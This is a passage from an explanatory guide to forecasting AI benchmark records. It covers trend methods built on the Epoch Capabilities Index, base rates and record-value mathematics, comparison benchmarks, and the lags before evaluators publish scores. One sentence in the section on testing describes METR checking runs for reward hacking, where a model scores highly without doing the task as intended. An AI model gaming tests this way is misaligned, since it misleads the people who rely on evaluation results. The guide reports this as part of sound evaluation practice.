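The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, for frontier models only. A root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors get extra weight.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
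|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

When a forecast starts from the release date, the extra step of going through Elo cuts the error by about a quarter, and going through the principal component cuts it by about a third. The extra step doesn't always help, since going from training compute through Elo was the worst of the six methods. Companies also rarely publish how much compute they used, which is another reason to start from the date.

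Even the best error, 8.2 points, is large for a forecast a few months ahead, since the SWE-bench Verified record rose by only 6.4 points in the last four months of 2025. A fitted curve also doesn't have to pass through the current record, so it can predict a lower value, even though a record can't fall. The sensible fix is to start from the current record and take only the slope from the fitted curve.

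More importantly, the backtest can't show how well a line fitted to older models predicts reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced these with o1 in September 2024, and they hardly figure in the data. Nearly all of the models came from a period when progress came mainly from larger training runs, so the errors only show how well the methods work while progress continues in much the same way. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, and the six benchmarks mostly consist of questions, whereas SWE-bench Verified has a model work as an agent over many steps.

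Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low. For SWE-bench Verified, they used Elo because ratings were available for almost every frontier model. They predicted 87% for January 2026 with the best scaffolds, about 6 points above the actual record.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An Elo rating reflects what people like in a chat, which may have little to do with how well a model fixes software. Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, serves the same purpose in a forecast but is based on benchmark scores.

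Such an index is hard to build because models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Old models were tested on benchmarks that are now too easy, and new ones are tested on benchmarks that didn't exist two years ago. The index links them through models that were tested on both. If model B was tested on an easy benchmark with model A and on a hard one with model C, B's results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be compared even though they share no benchmark.

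Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the first of ARC Prize's reasoning benchmarks, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

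A Bayesian method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that make the observed scores likely. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the published ECI is the average of that range. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other number is relative to those two. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend in the index over time comes from the scores.

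Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero, and it adjusts for known faulty questions. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses only the highest.

To predict a new model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, the forecaster estimates the model's ECI from its other results and puts it into the benchmark's curve. Suppose nobody had tested GPT-5.2 Pro on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI gives its ECI as 155.1, with a 90% interval of 153.0 to 157.2. The expected score is σ(0.21 × (155.1 − 145.4)), or 88%, and the ends of the interval give 83% and 92%.

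That range is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty about the model's general capability. Models also do better or worse on a particular benchmark than their general capability would predict. The index allows for this with a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and s measures how noisy the benchmark is. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation at an expected score of 88% is about 6.5 points, more than twice what the uncertainty about capability contributes.

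Real differences can be larger still. Epoch AI put o3 at 144.3 and GPT-5 mini at 144.1 in an older version of the index, both at high reasoning effort, but o3 scored 10% on FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 20%.

These individual strengths are especially important for records, because the model that sets a record may not be the most capable one overall. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has an ECI of 144.4 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. When it raised the SWE-bench Verified record to 74.5%, o3-pro had the highest ECI, at 147.5.

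Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields, which helps in forecasting records in those fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a general ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. Someone forecasting a coding record from the general index would have tracked Astra instead of Fable 5.1.

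A model needs at least four usable benchmark scores to get an ECI, so it may not have one in the first days after release. Companies sometimes optimise for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make a model look more capable than it is.

### Long windows and short ones

The formula for the straight line shows why short windows are risky. Rearranged, it reads

forecast = (1 + h/w) × R(t₀) − (h/w) × R(t₀ − w).

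Any error in the two records gets multiplied. If each is off by a random amount with standard deviation s, and the two errors are independent, the forecast is off by

s × √((1 + h/w)² + (h/w)²).

For a four-month horizon, this is 2.7s with a three-month window, 1.8s with six months and 1.4s with twelve. The shorter the window, the larger the forecast error caused by each point of luck in today's record.

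Long windows have the opposite problem, because they are slow to reflect a change of pace. Suppose that progress on an index jumps from 15 points a year to 29. Six months later, a twelve-month window covers six months at each pace and gives an average of 22 points a year. A forecaster using that window would expect a gain of 7.3 points over the next four months, while one using a six-month window would expect 9.7, which is the gain at the new pace.

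Epoch AI's list of frontier models makes it possible to check which problem was worse in practice. Take the best ECI at the end of each month from April 2025 to April 2026, and from each of those 13 dates draw a line four months ahead:

| Method | Average error (index points) | Largest error (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| Line from the last 3 months | 2.3 | 8.1 |
| Line from the last 6 months | 2.4 | 6.8 |
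| Line from the last 12 months | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| No change from today's record | 4.6 | 6.6 |

The twelve-month window did best, mainly because it avoided the largest errors. In the three months to the end of April 2026, the record rose from 155.1 to 161.7. A line through those two values reaches 170.6 at the end of August, but the actual record was 162.5. Short windows also produced forecasts that were too low. At the end of July 2025, the record had barely moved for three months, so the three-month line predicted 148.1 for the end of November, but the record reached 153.1.

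This test is small, and its 13 forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent cases. It uses scores that Epoch AI calculated in September 2026, which differ a little from those a forecaster would have had at the time. It also dates every score by the model's release, so it ignores publication lags.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a larger comparison to find the shape of the trend. It uses four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They again used an expanding window, adding one AI model at a time and measuring how well each curve predicted scores over the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose six months as the main test in advance.

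On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't targeted. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to detect.

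The result supports a compromise between long and short windows, which is to use all the data since the last real change in how companies build models and none from before it. Such a change is hard to recognise when it happens. In autumn 2024, a forecaster had only one or two reasoning models to look at and couldn't have known that they would start a new line of models. The date is unclear even in hindsight, as an earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration of the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

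With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. It also publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next model to reach the frontier, which combines uncertainty in the models' scores, in the fitted line, and in how far individual models fall from that line. For a model released on 31 December 2026, the line gives 169.9 and the interval runs from 166.2 to 176.3. The interval applies only if a model sets a record, so it doesn't include the chance that none does.

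### Did the pace change in 2026?

The scores of the first two frontier models after that analysis were mixed evidence for the projection. GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, scored 166, almost exactly on the line, which was at 165.3. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, when the line was at about 168 and the top of the interval was at about 174.

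A forecaster using any of the three windows would not have expected this. Projecting from the record at the end of July gives a forecast for the end of November of 163.5 with a three-month window, 167.4 with six months and 167.5 with twelve. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so the November figure isn't perfectly comparable, but the recalculation had moved recent scores by only about a point.

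One model near the edge of a 90% interval is weak evidence of a new trend, because about one in twenty should land above the interval even if nothing has changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided stronger evidence in the same month. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

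METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The clearest number comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then. The newer pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

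The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the method is correct. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR judged overall that neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

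The most important qualification when forecasting a record is that it belongs to whichever company is ahead. The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. Globaia explains that this lower figure would be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025, because catching up looks like acceleration. The figure would be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

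Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic's gain came partly from catching up to the record. On 29 September 2025, Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 146.9, about 3 points behind the record. By 9 June 2026, Anthropic held the record with Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. Its best score had risen by 15.6 points while the record rose by 12.5, so about a fifth of its gain came from closing the gap rather than raising the record.

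METR's data also included unreleased models, so the public record could lag behind METR's trend for a while. Fable 5.2's score may be the first public sign of the faster pace.

How long the speed-up will last depends on its cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI helping with the research, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The data fit both a one-time jump to a higher pace and a feedback loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. The two would look much alike over a few months, so a short-term forecaster mainly has to decide how much of the speed-up is real.

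The effect of that decision on a forecast depends on the benchmark's slope. At 14 index points a year, the frontier gains 4.7 points in four months, and at twice that pace it gains 9.3. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a record of 50% would rise to 73% at the old pace and 88% at the doubled one, a difference of 15 percentage points. With WeirdML's shallower slope, the same record would rise to 59% or 68%, a difference of 9 percentage points.

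## How often is a record broken, and by how much?

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past periods. It helps a forecaster estimate how likely a record is to stand until the closing date, which a trend line doesn't show because it gives only a single value for that date. For a benchmark record, the forecaster counts past records, measures the time between them and the size of each jump, and then checks how often the record was broken, and by how much, in periods as long as the question's.

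### Counting records on SWE-bench Verified

For this section, the table of SWE-bench Verified records up to August 2025 needs one more row. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic reported in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0%, higher than any publicly available model at the time. With that row added, there are seven records after the 33.2% that OpenAI published for GPT-4o on 13 August 2024.

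| New record | Jump in points | Wait since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0%, 22 October 2024 | 15.8 | 70 days |
| 54.2%, before December 2024 | 5.2 | Under 6 weeks |
| 62.2%, December 2024 | 8.0 | Exact dates unclear |
| 64.6%, January 2025 | 2.4 | Exact dates unclear |
| 70%, by 8 May 2025 | 5.4 | Over two months |
| 72.7%, 22 May 2025 | 2.7 | At least 14 days |
| 74.5%, 5 August 2025 | 1.8 | 75 days |

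The median jump is 5.2 points. Three of the seven waits lasted more than two months.

Seven is a minimum, because some rows probably combine several smaller records. Epoch AI mentions a score of 55.0% for Amazon's Q Developer Agent, which would split the December jump into 0.8 and 7.2 points. The released version of o3 scored 69.1% in April 2025, which would also split the 5.4-point jump and bring the count to nine if the rules accept OpenAI's scores on 477 tasks.

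News reports can also misstate the size of a jump. McKay wrote in *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3* that o3 had held the top spot since April, overlooking the 72.7% that Claude Sonnet 4 scored in May. Anyone who took the previous record from that article would put the August jump at 5.4 points instead of 1.8.

The count is different again on the official SWE-bench leaderboard, which accepts any coding system. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) examined its 99 entries up to 17 July 2025. Anthropic had reached 73.2%, the small company Refact.ai had reached 74.4% in June, and ByteDance led with 75.2%. Opus 4.1's 74.5% in August was therefore not a record on that list. By 18 September the top score was 76.8%, according to the follow-up paper, *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026). Each of these records beat the previous one by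 0.8 to 1.6 points. Records tend to be more frequent and smaller on a list open to many competing teams than on one limited to big model launches.

In the year before 31 August 2025, the record rose 29.0 points in the first four months and an average of about 6.2 points per four months over the next eight. Adding 6.2 points to 74.5% gives 80.7%, which is 0.2 points below the actual 80.9%.

Three periods is a very small sample. Starting a new four-month window every month gives more periods, but they overlap and so count some of the same jumps. For example, the windows that start at the end of January, February and March 2025 all show the same gain of 8.1 points.

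### If records arrived at random

The simplest model gives a new record the same chance of arriving on any day, however long ago the last one came. If records arrive at an average rate of λ per month, the probability of none in T months is

P(no record) = e^(−λT).

At 0.5 records a month, the chance of three months without one is e^(−1.5), or 22%. SWE-bench Verified had four records in the first eight months of 2025, which is also 0.5 a month. At that rate, the chance of no record in the four months from 31 August was e^(−2), or 14%. Estimating the rate from all seven records since August 2024 lowers the chance to 11%, and counting nine records over that period lowers it to 6%.

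The estimate is quite uncertain, even though those numbers are similar. A count of four random events has a standard error of about √4 = 2, so the true rate could easily have been 0.25 or 0.75 records a month. The chance of no record in four months would be 37% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one.

Adding jump sizes gives a forecast of the record itself. Suppose the number of records in the four months follows this model, with an average of two, and each jump is equally likely to be any of the four seen in 2025, which were 2.4, 5.4, 2.7 and 1.8 points. The median forecast is 79.9%, and the record has a 44% chance of reaching 80%. The 80% interval runs from 74.5% to 87.1%. Its lower end is the existing record, because the chance of no change is above 10%. The interval is probably a little too wide, since the 5.4-point jump may have been two smaller ones.

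Real launches cluster rather than arriving at random. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. The Decoder presented Anthropic's launch as preparation for OpenAI's. For the same average rate, clustering leaves longer gaps between clusters. If records always came in pairs a few days apart, a rate of 0.5 records a month would mean only 0.25 pairs a month. The chance of three months without a record would then rise from 22% to e^(−0.75), or 47%.

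Clustered launches also raise the record by less than separate ones. GPT-5 scored about 75%, so even if its score had been eligible under the rules, it would have raised the record by only about half a point.

A regular release schedule has the opposite effect. A company that launches a new model every ten weeks will rarely go a whole quarter without a launch, but the formula gives a 27% chance of that at the same average rate. Companies also announce their plans. In *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), Anthropic promised "substantially larger improvements to our models in the coming weeks". A forecaster who read that on 31 August had good reason to put the chance of no record below 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the record to 77.2% on 29 September.

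### The mathematics of records

The formula assumes that records keep coming at a steady rate. Whether they do depends on whether the competitors are improving.

Suppose first that every score is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. After n draws, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. The tenth model has a 10% chance and the hundredth has 1%. This holds for any distribution in which ties are impossible. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) gives the expected number of records among n draws as roughly ln(n) + 0.577, counting the first draw. For 133 draws, that is about 5.5.

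Records therefore become steadily rarer. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) describes them as arriving at random on a logarithmic time scale. About as many records are expected between the 10th and 20th draws as between the 100th and 200th.

More competitors can produce new records even if nobody gets better. *Records in a changing world* describes a model by Yang in which a batch of new competitors arrives at each step. The chance that the new batch contains a record is its share of everyone who has competed so far. The official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard grew from 99 entries to 133 between 17 July and 18 September 2025. Without any improvement, the 34 new entries would have had a 34/133, or 26%, chance of containing a record. The record's rise from 75.2% to 76.8% is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence that the systems had improved.

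That calculation wrongly treats all entries as equal competitors. Martinez and Franch noted that many of the August entries ran different models on the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The weak models had almost no chance of leading, so counting them overstates the possible effect of luck.

*Evolution of athletic records* (2007) showed that sports records, too, keep improving even when athletes' abilities stay constant. It found real improvement in only 20–50% of the world-record disciplines it studied. Yang had tried to explain Olympic records by population growth, estimating that the number of potential competitors grew by about 8% between Games. In the long run, that implies a 1 − 1/1.08, or about 7%, chance of a record at each Games. Yang concluded that population growth alone couldn't explain how often athletes broke records.

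This led Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick to add steady improvement, in a paper of 1985 and then in *Records in the presence of a linear trend* (1987), which used data from the 400 and 800 metre races. In their model, the nth result is

Xₙ = Yₙ + cn,

where Yₙ is the random part and c is the improvement from one result to the next. If c is above zero and the random part has a finite average, the chance that a new result is a record no longer falls towards zero. It settles at a constant level.

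Franke and colleagues give an exact formula for one case, in which Y follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. If c is measured in units of the distribution's scale, the chance that the nth result is a record is

pₙ = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc)),

which approaches 1 − e^(−c) as n grows.

Suppose that serious contenders improve by an average of 0.9 points per launch, and that their scores vary around this trend with a scale of 3 points (a standard deviation of about 3.8). Then c is 0.3, and after the first few launches each new model has about a 26% chance of setting a record. Without improvement, the hundredth model would have a 1% chance. Two serious launches a month would therefore produce about 0.52 records a month with improvement at this rate, close to the rate on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

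Under the same assumptions, the median jump is 2.6 points and the average is 3.5, because a few large jumps pull the average up. About one new record in 21 beats the old one by more than 10 points. Over many launches, the record rises by an average of 0.26 × 3.5, or 0.9 points per launch, which is the same rate at which the models improve. A trend line and a count of records should therefore give the same average gain, but the count also gives the chance of no change and the spread of possible results.

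In the Gumbel case, one record has no effect on the chance of the next. In simulations with other distributions, Franke and colleagues found that one record tends to make another less likely soon afterward. A model that beats the record by a wide margin makes it harder for the next few models to set a new one.

### A second estimate from release schedules

Forecasters can also start from the companies most likely to set a record. For each company i, let rᵢ be the chance that it releases a serious contender during the period, and qᵢ the chance that this model sets a record if it appears. If the companies act independently and each releases at most one such model,

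P(at least one record) = 1 − (1 − r₁q₁)(1 − r₂q₂)(1 − r₃q₃)

for three companies.

Anthropic's schedule gives a starting point for r. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between. Two new flagships in the 153 days after Fable 5 is about 0.4 a month. At that rate, the random-arrival formula gives a 70% chance of at least one flagship in three months. The true chance is probably higher because Anthropic's launches have been more regular than random. In 2025, for example, Opus 4.1 came 75 days after Claude 4, and Sonnet 4.5 came 55 days after Opus 4.1.

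The chance q is harder to estimate, because the same model can set a record on one benchmark and fall well short on another. Some launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026 had these results:

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Benchmark | Score | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | No, 0.3 points short |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 162.5 | Yes, by less than 1 point |
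| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Yes, by almost 70 points |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | No, at least 7.8 points short |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | Yes, by 5 points |

Google reported Gemini's score, which is listed on a SWE-bench tracker kept by the software company Steel. Bogaart and colleagues gave the record before Fable 5.2 as Astra's 169, but Epoch AI had put Astra at 166 in September. When an index changes like this, the old and new records have to come from the same version, so Fable 5.2's gain is 5 points rather than 8.

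Results vary so much between benchmarks that the best guide to q is the company's past results on that benchmark. Between October 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 set single-attempt records. It is unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did, because Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* gives it 70.3%, above the 64.6% record of January 2025, but doesn't state the number of attempts.

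Three out of four suggests a q of 75%. With so few cases, it is safer to pull the estimate towards 50%. Laplace's rule does this by adding an imaginary success and failure, which gives 4/6, or 67%. A forecaster should lower the estimate if the company has fallen behind, or if its next model looks like a minor update.

Suppose a forecaster settles on these numbers for a three-month question:

| Company | Chance of a launch (r) | Chance that it sets a record (q) | Both |
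|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Google | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Apart from Anthropic's 70% chance of a launch, these numbers are illustrative. The chance that none of the three sets a record is 0.58 × 0.72 × 0.85, or 35%, so the chance that at least one does is 65%. If all three launches were certain, that chance would rise to 82%, so confirmed launch dates can improve a forecast more than a better estimate of the trend.

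The formula leaves out other companies, outside teams with better scaffolds, and second launches by the same company, all of which make a record more likely. It also treats the companies as independent. If they tend to launch in the same weeks, or if a chip shortage delays them all, the chance of a period without a record is higher than 35%.

### Why a few jumps are enormous

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported figures for o3 on FrontierMath that amount to a jump of about 23 points, from roughly 2% to 25.2%. If jumps followed the Gumbel example above, only about one record in 1,700 would be that large. The example uses made-up numbers, but changing them a little wouldn't make a 23-point jump ordinary. The example assumes that each model is a slightly better draw from the same kind of distribution. That assumption fails for o3, which was one of the new reasoning models.

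*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes similar large jumps in some athletic records, especially in long-distance running and throwing, and attributes them to sudden changes such as the introduction or banning of certain drugs. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 also depended partly on a change to the scaffold.

The size of a jump also depends on the resolution rule. If the rule accepted only Epoch AI's own results, o3 might not have set a FrontierMath record, because its released version scored slightly below o3-mini's 11%.

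The size of o3's jump on SWE-bench Verified depends on the baseline and on whether its score counts. o3 scored 71.7%, which was 22.8 points above OpenAI's previous model, o1. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* compared it with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 51.8%, and called the 20-point gap unprecedented. But an outside team's system reached 62.2% in the month o3 was announced, so o3 beat the best accepted score by 9.5 points. Under the AI Digest survey's rules, the jump was zero because the organisers rejected o3's score.

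A bell curve centred on the average jump makes medium-sized jumps too common and very large ones almost impossible. A simple alternative uses two kinds of jump. Suppose 95% of records add about 2 points and 5% add about 20, and the forecaster expects two records during the period. The chance of at least one large jump is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10%. Large jumps hardly change the median, and they are just too rare to move the top of an 80% interval, which leaves 10% above it. But they account for almost all of the chance that the record rises by 15 points or more. A forecaster asked about such a threshold should spend most of the effort on the 5% of records that are large jumps.

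### Choosing past benchmarks for comparison

A new benchmark has no history of its own, and even an old one has too few records to show how often very large jumps occur. Forecasters therefore borrow results from other benchmarks, known as a comparison class. Four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey show how much the choice matters. The scores are those in Epoch AI's analysis, without o3's announced results at the start:

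| Benchmark | Start of the forecast | End of 2025 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 1.24 |
| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 47.0 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40.7% | 38.7 | 3.52 |

Even a forecaster who knew the gains on the other three benchmarks would have predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified by using their average. Adding the average gain in points to the starting score of 55.0% gives 99.6%, and using the average gain in log-odds gives 94%. Leaving out FrontierMath, which started near zero, lowers the forecast only to 91%, still about 10 points too high.

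Part of the reason may be how much attention each benchmark had already received. By late 2024, many teams had targeted SWE-bench Verified, while work on computer use was at an earlier stage. Anthropic's October 2024 launch post reported 14.9% on OSWorld for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. Scores on a neglected benchmark can rise very fast at first because nobody has yet tried the obvious improvements. The table also overstates the Cybench gain by 10 points, because the survey's 35% baseline missed o1's 45%.

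A fair comparison class has similar tasks, a similar starting score, similar attention from developers and scores from the same kind of source. It should also cover periods of the same length, because dividing a yearly gain by three gives only the average for four months, and the whole gain may come in one jump. For the August 2025 question, the best class was probably SWE-bench Verified's own record since January, which met all these conditions but contained only four jumps.

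Adding more benchmarks helps only if people are still using them. Martinez and Franch found that teams had mostly moved from SWE-bench Lite to SWE-bench Verified, and on 18 September 2025 the newest entry on Lite was almost three months old. Lite's record rose from 55% in January 2025 to 60% soon afterwards, and then to just 60.3%. This plateau shows that teams stopped submitting, but it is little evidence of whether models stopped improving. Although Lite looks like an ideal match for Verified, because its 300 tasks come from the same original collection, including it would make a quiet period on an active benchmark look more likely than it is.

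Choosing only famous cases causes the opposite error, overestimating how often records are broken and by how much. People remember o3 on FrontierMath because the jump was so large, but a record that stays flat for four months attracts little attention. The forecaster should choose the benchmarks and periods before looking at their gains, and include periods without a new record.

Past jumps can also mislead forecasters if their causes won't recur. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks had appeared in training data. If memorised answers contributed to past gains, scores on a benchmark with private tasks may rise more slowly. Epoch AI's test upgrade in February 2026 also raised scores, although the models themselves had not improved. A forecaster who counted that rise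 as a jump would wrongly expect future models to produce similar gains.

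## How does the timing of announcements and leaderboard entries change the forecast?

If a question can be resolved with the developer's own numbers, the publication lag is usually zero. If it requires a score from a named independent evaluator, the lag can range from zero to more than two months, and some models never get a score. A forecaster who ignores the lag will expect some records too early and overlook others that are already pending.

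### How long do scores take to appear?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the clearest data because it logs the day METR added each model. The table compares those dates with the models' release dates. The later release dates come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* and from a SWE-bench table on the AI directory There's An AI For That.

Other evaluators' dates are harder to find. The SWE-bench team published a post on GPT-5's results the day after the model's release. But the software developer Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, described the team's official leaderboard as "infrequently updated". He was reporting a full run on the current models, so for some of them we know only that a score was up by 19 February 2026. A dash means we have no date.

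| Model | Released | Developer's score | SWE-bench team or Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Same day | – | 1 day later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | SWE-bench, 8 August 2025 | 1 day earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Same day | – | 1 day later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | – | 77 days later |
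| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | Same day | – | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Same day | SWE-bench, by 19 February 2026 | 25 days later |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Same day | Epoch AI, 23 January 2026 (Pro version) | 55 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Same day | SWE-bench, by 19 February 2026 | 15 days later |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | – | 55 days later |

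METR's average lag was 23 days, but only Opus 4.5 had a lag close to that. Five of the ten models in the table had a time horizon within a day of release, and the other five got one 15 to 77 days after release. (GPT-5's negative lag is probably a one-day error in the log.) Both Gemini models had lags of almost two months or longer, so forecasters should probably allow more time for METR to test a Google model than one from OpenAI or Anthropic, although two cases are weak evidence.

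In *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch AI wrote that it would often add results on the day of a model's release. But Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Mathematics on FrontierMath Tier 4* dates GPT-5.2 Pro's result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 23 January 2026, 43 days after the model's release.

Some leaderboards add models in batches. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that Google's Android Bench, a test of programming for Android phones, added eight models on 8 July 2026, including Claude Fable 5. The previous additions were on 9 June. If batches come every 30 days, a model waits 15 days on average, even if testing takes no time. For such a leaderboard, the forecaster needs to know whether another batch is due before the question closes.

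### Why testing takes weeks

METR estimates that evaluating a model takes one to two weeks or more. Its staff set up access to the model, choose a scaffold and try it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on every task in the main set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could finish in a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards the staff look for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Several people check the suspicious runs before METR calculates the result.

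METR can publish on launch day only if it gets the model early. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the November release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2025). The developer therefore has some control over when an independent score appears, and a forecaster can't assume that METR will get early access to the next model.

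Without early access, evaluators depend on the public API, which may be missing or faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy when none of them had an API, so Epoch AI's staff typed the problems into the companies' web apps and graded the answers by hand. Once GPT-5 Pro had an API, Epoch AI reran it, and it again solved six problems, though not all the same ones. GPT-5.2 Pro had an API, but according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, requests kept timing out, so the staff again used the website. The model scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%.

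Willison suggested that OpenAI's best coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, might be missing from the February SWE-bench run because it had no API. METR added its time horizon for the model one day after Willison's post, so some evaluators can apparently test a model before others have access.

Epoch AI says unreliable hosts are a main reason why testing open-weight models takes so long, because evaluators often have to try several before they can reproduce a known score. They could use the developer's own service instead, but it often has weaker data protection, which is a risk for a benchmark with secret questions.

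Cost matters more for small teams. One run of Claude Opus 4 on Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task version of the benchmark, cost about $403. At that price per task, all 500 tasks would cost about $4,000. A newer model with a simple scaffold can cost much less. The evaluation company Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at $1.29 per task on its SWE-bench page, or about $645 for the full set. Vals AI has since archived that page, so new models won't be scored there even if they are cheap to test.

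Grading one model can also change the scores of others. While grading GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two of the 48 problems and gave extra credit to four other model settings that had solved one or both of them. Each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points, so an old model's score can rise by that much without a new run.

### What does a lag change in the forecast?

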